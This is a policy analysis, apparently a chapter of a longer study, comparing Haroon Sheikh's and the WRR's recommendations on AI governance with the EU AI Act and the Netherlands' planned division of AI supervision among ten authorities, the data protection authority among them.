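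But someone who complains under Article 85 has no explicit right to a decision. EU data protection law is stronger because it lets people go to court if the authority ignores their complaint. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk category, so it will probably have little effect before December 2027. The Act also doesn't give victims a general right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so claims depend mostly on national law and the EU's rules on defective products.

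### "Legislation prevents innovation"

Sheikh has apparently published no detailed assessment of the adopted Act under his own name, though he may have commented on it in his column for the newspaper NRC, which is mentioned in the Digital Society Conference's *Haroon Sheikh* (2025). The nearest thing to an assessment is *Digitale strategische autonomie*, a factsheet for the Dutch parliament by Sheikh and Prins (2025). It distinguishes five meanings of digital autonomy: being competitive in AI, being dominant in it, offering public alternatives, being safe from foreign disruption, and controlling technology by setting rules and standards. Sheikh and Prins give the AI Act as an example of the last. That places the Act in a strategy for European independence, but they did not assess whether the Act works.

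He has been clearer about regulation in general. In his 2023 interview with de Jong, Sheikh called innovation and economic development "perfectly compatible" with protecting values. He blamed Europe's lag on limited ambition, the lack of a strategic approach, and poor planning and fundraising. Sheikh agreed when de Jong asked whether Europeans were using privacy as an excuse. He added that people in China and the United States also worry about ethics, so Europeans flatter themselves if they think they are behind because only they have scruples.

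Two years later he returned to the subject in a talk about Eurostack, a plan for Europe to build more of its own digital technology, from chips and cloud services to applications. He had been a contributing expert to the report *EuroStack* (Bria, Timmers and Gernone, 2025). His slides, *De geopolitiek van digitalisering* (June 2025), include one on why the plan might fail. The phrase "Wetgeving verhindert innovatie" ("Legislation prevents innovation") appears there in quotation marks. Below it, the heading "serious constraints" covers political unity and the fiscal task of paying for the plan. The layout suggests that he did not consider legislation a serious constraint, which would fit what he said in 2023. But slides alone don't show what he told the audience, and this one was about legislation and Eurostack rather than the AI Act in particular.

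Other researchers agree with at least part of his diagnosis. The Dutch research organisation TNO called the opposition between regulation and innovation too simple, and pointed to low research spending, fragmented capital markets and bottlenecks in digital infrastructure. Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026) argued that weakening users' rights was unlikely to help Europe catch up with the United States.

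Companies see it differently. A letter from 44 chief executives who wanted the Commission to delay the Act by two years prompted the debate in *By regulating AI we can prevent harm* (Stikker, 2025). In *Europe's AI overregulation*, Erixon (2026) wrote that he had counted 74 European AI companies that had left because of the Act, and that someone in one of his audiences had then found 136. These counts are weak evidence because they are personal tallies, and a start-up that moves to America may be going as much to find investors as to avoid regulation. The high-risk rules also did not yet apply, although a company might reasonably leave before they did.

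The evidence of a burden is better where the Act overlaps with older laws. The white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), which draws on interviews with organisations, describes particular difficulties where the Act overlaps with EU laws on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Small and medium-sized companies often struggle to work out which rules apply and how to show that they comply with all of them. To address this, the 2026 amendment lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements where certain product laws already give equivalent protection. This brings the Act a little closer to the sector-specific rules that Sheikh and colleagues preferred.

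The EU's own legislators have also conceded that the burden was heavier than expected, which they blamed on the late standards and delays in setting up national supervision and testing. A company cannot easily comply with a requirement before anyone has worked out what it means in practice. Sheikh may still be right that strong protection and innovation are compatible, but his published remarks do not address the burden of rules that overlap or arrive unfinished. Capital and ambition would not remove that burden, and small companies have the fewest lawyers to help them with it.

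## Who should supervise AI in the Netherlands and the EU

In *Mission AI*, Sheikh and colleagues advised the Dutch government against creating a single AI regulator or an AI ministry, which they considered premature, though either might be useful later. For the time being, they recommended that existing supervisors oversee AI in their own sectors and that a new coordination centre connect them. The government rejected the centre. In 2026 it proposed ten supervisors for the AI Act, with one doing most of the new work. General-purpose AI models fall outside this arrangement because the European Commission supervises them.

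### The case against one regulator

When the Dutch report came out, people in the Netherlands were calling for a ministry for digitalisation and a supervisory body for algorithms. Sheikh and colleagues saw the appeal of a general regulator that could call on specialists. But a regulator needs a defined field and some overarching principles, and they thought nobody yet knew enough about AI's risks to define the field or set the principles.

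The variety of AI was a further problem. Supervision that suits a self-driving car makes little sense for a smart refrigerator that orders food. A regulator responsible for both would probably write general rules and then need many exceptions. According to the WRR, a central "algorithm authority" would need thorough knowledge of the rules and practices in fields as different as healthcare, transport and defence, which it called "a near impossible challenge". The authority might also duplicate the work of existing supervisors, would take a lot of time and money to set up, and could lead people to expect too much of it.

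Sheikh and colleagues also worried that Dutch supervisors already had far-reaching enforcement powers, while the law did too little to protect the people and companies they investigated. In their view, a mandate covering all of AI would make this worse. Parliament also has less control over tasks it delegates to independent agencies.

These last objections do not fit well with the word "premature". A regulator's field may become easier to define as knowledge of AI's risks grows, but its mandate will still be huge in twenty years. The WRR did not say how a government could tell when to create a central body. It did expect new institutions to emerge eventually, as they had for the car. The Netherlands has separate bodies for vehicle registration, driving tests and the safety of taxis and buses. That precedent supports dividing the work by task, but it also shows that a technology can need its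 own supervisors.

### A centre without powers

The WRR was not satisfied with the existing arrangements either. Many officials were running into questions about AI that they did not know how to answer, and they had no structured way to work on them together. It recommended that supervisors do more to monitor AI in their own fields and report back to policymakers and legislators, in line with the step-by-step approach to rules. It also proposed the coordination centre, with four functions:

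- **Platform:** The centre would help government bodies work together and be a contact point for international organisations, especially the EU.
- **Knowledge:** It would keep track of AI projects inside and outside government, perhaps in an annual monitor that parliament would review.
- **Facilitation:** It would help carry out the report's other recommendations, for instance by developing an AI licence for government employees.
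- **Positioning:** It would be independent but fall under one or more ministries, and a council of outside experts could advise it.

The last item describes the centre's position in government more than what it would do. In slides for parliament's digital affairs committee, Prins and colleagues listed two clearer tasks instead: putting developments on the political agenda and serving as the official contact point under the AI Act.

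Because the centre would have no power to make policy, at least initially, the WRR wanted a ministerial subcommittee that could act quickly on the centre's findings. The Cyber Security Council, another advisory body, had already proposed such a subcommittee for cyber resilience, and the WRR wanted that subcommittee to discuss AI as well. Without ministers' support, the centre could have ended up only producing reports. It would still have had no power to make supervisors agree with each other, even with that support.

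### What the cabinet chose instead

In its October 2022 reply, Kabinet's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2022), the cabinet agreed that AI was too broad for any one ministry and that supervisors could help spot conflicts between law and practice. It also announced an "algorithm supervisor" for 2023.

The governing parties had put the plan for this supervisor in their coalition agreement of December 2021, and it did not come from the WRR. In their advice to the interior ministry, *Inrichting algoritmetoezicht*, Nas and Ouburg (2022) called the decision a direct result of public anger over the childcare benefits scandal.

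The algorithm supervisor became a directorate of the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority, with a budget of only €1 million in 2023, rising to €3.6 million a year from 2026. The advisers Nas and Ouburg calculated that the 2023 budget would pay for about six and a half full-time employees. These employees would have to support at least 22 existing supervisors, and Nas and Ouburg expected no visible improvement in supervision in the first year.

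The directorate also received no power over the other supervisors. The state secretary for digitalisation told parliament in a letter of May 2023 that the directorate had no casting vote (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2023). Its tasks are to share warnings that concern several sectors, improve cooperation and help supervisors interpret rules in the same way. If an AI system in healthcare processes personal data, for example, both the healthcare inspectorate and the AP may have the power to act, and they must work out between themselves how to use it.

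This covered part of what the WRR had wanted from a coordination centre. In the committee debate of January 2023, recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2023), the economics minister, Micky Adriaansens, argued that a separate centre was unnecessary because of the directorate, a new committee of civil servants and the Netherlands AI Coalition, a partnership of about 500 organisations. Van Weerdenburg, a member for the right-wing PVV, called the cabinet's reply an evasive manoeuvre and its system of coordination a patchwork. She wanted an independent centre that anyone in society could turn to. Two months later, she and Van Haga again cited the WRR's proposal in *Motie van de leden Van Weerdenburg en Van Haga* (2023).

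Adriaansens was right that coordination already existed, but it was spread over several groups. The directorate worked mainly with supervisors, the committee with ministries, and the coalition with companies, researchers and civil society. The WRR had wanted a single centre to connect policy, implementation and supervision, supported by a committee of ministers. According to the Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, some supervisors warned in March 2023 of the risks of having too many consultative bodies. At the time, there was an AI working group with more than twenty members and a platform of four digital supervisors, which was about to create two new "chambers".

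### Ten supervisors, one with most of the work

The AI Act requires each country to designate market surveillance authorities. The cabinet asked the AP and the Rijksinspectie Digitale Infrastructuur (RDI), which inspects digital infrastructure, to consult the other supervisors and propose a division of the work. Their final advice, *3e advies toezichtsstructuur AI-verordening* (2024), recommended that existing product inspectors also supervise the AI in those products. For the other high-risk uses and the bans, the AP and RDI wanted a small group of authorities that would work closely with sector inspectorates. They did not think every inspectorate could take on this role, because the Act covers the whole chain from developer to user and treats AI as a product.

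They wanted the supervisors to deal with the law's complexity among themselves, so that companies would not have to. This will sometimes be difficult. For instance, if AI in a factory machine fails and makes food unsafe, it is unclear whether the labour inspectorate or the food authority should take the case.

The cabinet adopted most of the advice. In a letter of 20 April 2026, Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2026), it presented a draft law with ten market surveillance authorities:

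| Authority | Main responsibilities under the draft |
|---|---|
| Data protection authority (AP) | Most high-risk uses, bans and transparency duties |
| Digital infrastructure inspectorate (RDI) | Radio equipment and part of critical infrastructure |
| Transport inspectorate (ILT) | Pleasure boats, cableways and part of critical infrastructure |
| Financial markets authority (AFM) and central bank (DNB) | Financial services |
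| Food and product safety authority (NVWA) | Toys, gas appliances and consumer machinery |
| Labour inspectorate (NLA) | Lifts, pressure equipment and professional machinery |
| Healthcare inspectorate (IGJ) | Medical devices |
| Procurator general at the Supreme Court | High-risk AI in most courts |
| Chair of the Council of State's judicial division | High-risk AI in that division |

The RDI would also be the national contact point and would share the task of coordination with the AP.

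The use of existing supervisors matches what Sheikh and colleagues recommended, but there is no evidence that they influenced it. The AI Act points to the existing authorities for regulated products and financial institutions, and the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat saw no reason to deviate. The ministry named the supervisors' advice as its starting point. The AP's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said the cabinet had adopted almost all of that advice, according to the trade publication Security Management. The clearest trace of *Mission AI* in the 2026 letter is the cabinet's use of the word "systeemtechnologie" to describe AI.

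The AP's large share of supervision is harder to reconcile with the book. The authority would supervise AI in fields including schools, recruitment, policing and asylum decisions, which brings it fairly close to the general regulator that Sheikh and colleagues advised against. In the 2023 debate, Rajkowski, a member for the liberal VVD, had already raised the problem of expertise. She described a flower auction that was working on AI to move its trolleys, and argued that the AP would need to understand such sectors as well as human rights.

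The cabinet also argued from expertise, but reached the opposite conclusion. It said that if separate inspectorates supervised these fields, each would need new powers and would have to learn about AI and market surveillance. Sheikh and colleagues had worried mainly that a central body would lack sector knowledge. Both concerns are valid, so the AP will need the inspectorates' help. The Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat expected them to make agreements about this, but in April 2026 the supervisors were still working out what their new tasks would cost.

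The AP's field is clearer than that of the regulator Sheikh and colleagues had in mind, because the Act lists about 30 high-risk uses in eight areas. Their objection about power still applies. Under the draft, the AP would keep its AI Act work separate from its data protection work, and the board member responsible would have to consent to decisions under the Act. This would prevent one task from taking over the other, but a single organisation would still hold both sets of powers.

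### "Way too slowly"

The Netherlands missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating its authorities. The cabinet accepted the delay because it wanted to design the system carefully. The bill implementing the AI Act was still a draft on 11 June 2026, when AFM's *Uitvoeringstoets inzake Uitvoeringswet AI-verordening* (2026) assessed whether the financial markets authority could carry it out. In May, the justice minister had requested advice on the bill from the council for the judiciary, the Raad voor de rechtspraak (2026). After these consultations, the bill still had to go to the council of ministers, the Council of State and both houses of parliament, so it had little chance of becoming law before the end of 2026.

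The Act applies directly, but the Dutch authorities formally gain their new powers only when the national law takes effect. This matters most for the bans, which have applied since February 2025, although the AP can already intervene under data protection law if a banned system processes personal data unlawfully. The postponement of the main high-risk rules gives the government more time to arrange the rest of the supervision.

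Sheikh had complained about the pace three years earlier, telling de Jong in May 2023, "It's all progressing way too slowly." He was speaking about the response to the report in general, including its advice to specialise in a few sectors such as agriculture and healthcare. He said the government was preoccupied with putting out fires, and that Dutch politics was too fragmented and lacked the courage for long-term plans. The history of the algorithm supervisor supports this criticism. After a scandal, the government had a supervisor running about a year after the coalition agreement, but the coordination centre, which was meant for the long term, came to nothing.

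The WRR had also taken a long time. The cabinet asked for its advice on 11 June 2018, according to the Ministerie van Economische Zaken en Klimaat's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2021), and received it almost three and a half years later.

The delay also weakens one of the WRR's arguments against a new regulator, that such bodies take a long time to establish. Dividing the work among existing supervisors has also taken a long time, though a new regulator might have taken even longer. The supervisors sent their first interim advice in November 2023 and their last a year later, and the cabinet then took another 17 months to publish a draft.

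### General-purpose models and the Commission

The EU chose a central supervisor for general-purpose AI models, the Commission, which works through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict them or withdraw them from the market, and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities will often remain responsible for the systems that companies build with these models. The AP and RDI noted that the AI Office can also supervise a system if the same company provides both the system and the model.

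Sheikh does not seem to have discussed this arrangement, so its implications for his position have to be inferred from the book's arguments. Most of these arguments are weaker here. The field is fairly well defined, since the Act sets out which models it covers and what their developers must do. The AI Office can examine how a model works and what it can do without becoming an expert on every school or hospital that uses it. Central supervision also avoids the waste of having authorities in 27 countries separately test a model that may be behind thousands of applications.

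In that sense the arrangement fits the book, which left room for a central body once its value was clear. But the book also assumed that people would have to learn more about AI's risks before defining what such a body should supervise. EU legislators defined this soon after ChatGPT appeared, while the risks of these models were still poorly understood. This suggests that a central supervisor can work despite limited knowledge if legislators give it a narrow task. It does not support having one regulator for all uses of AI, which would still need to know about both cars and refrigerators.

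The concern about power remains. Companies can challenge fines before the EU's Court of Justice, but the Commission also conducts the EU's trade policy and promotes its industry, and those interests could affect how it treats a large American developer. A specialised agency might be more independent, but Sheikh and colleagues would probably have had doubts about democratic control over that too.

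Supervising models and systems separately also creates a practical problem. Suppose a medical device contains another company's language model and gives patients dangerous advice. The healthcare inspectorate may hear of it first, but the fault may lie in the model, which the AI Office supervises. If hospitals in several countries report similar cases, somebody has to recognise the pattern and pass it on. The book's recommendation that supervisors share what they learn is therefore no less important when there is a central authority in Brussels.
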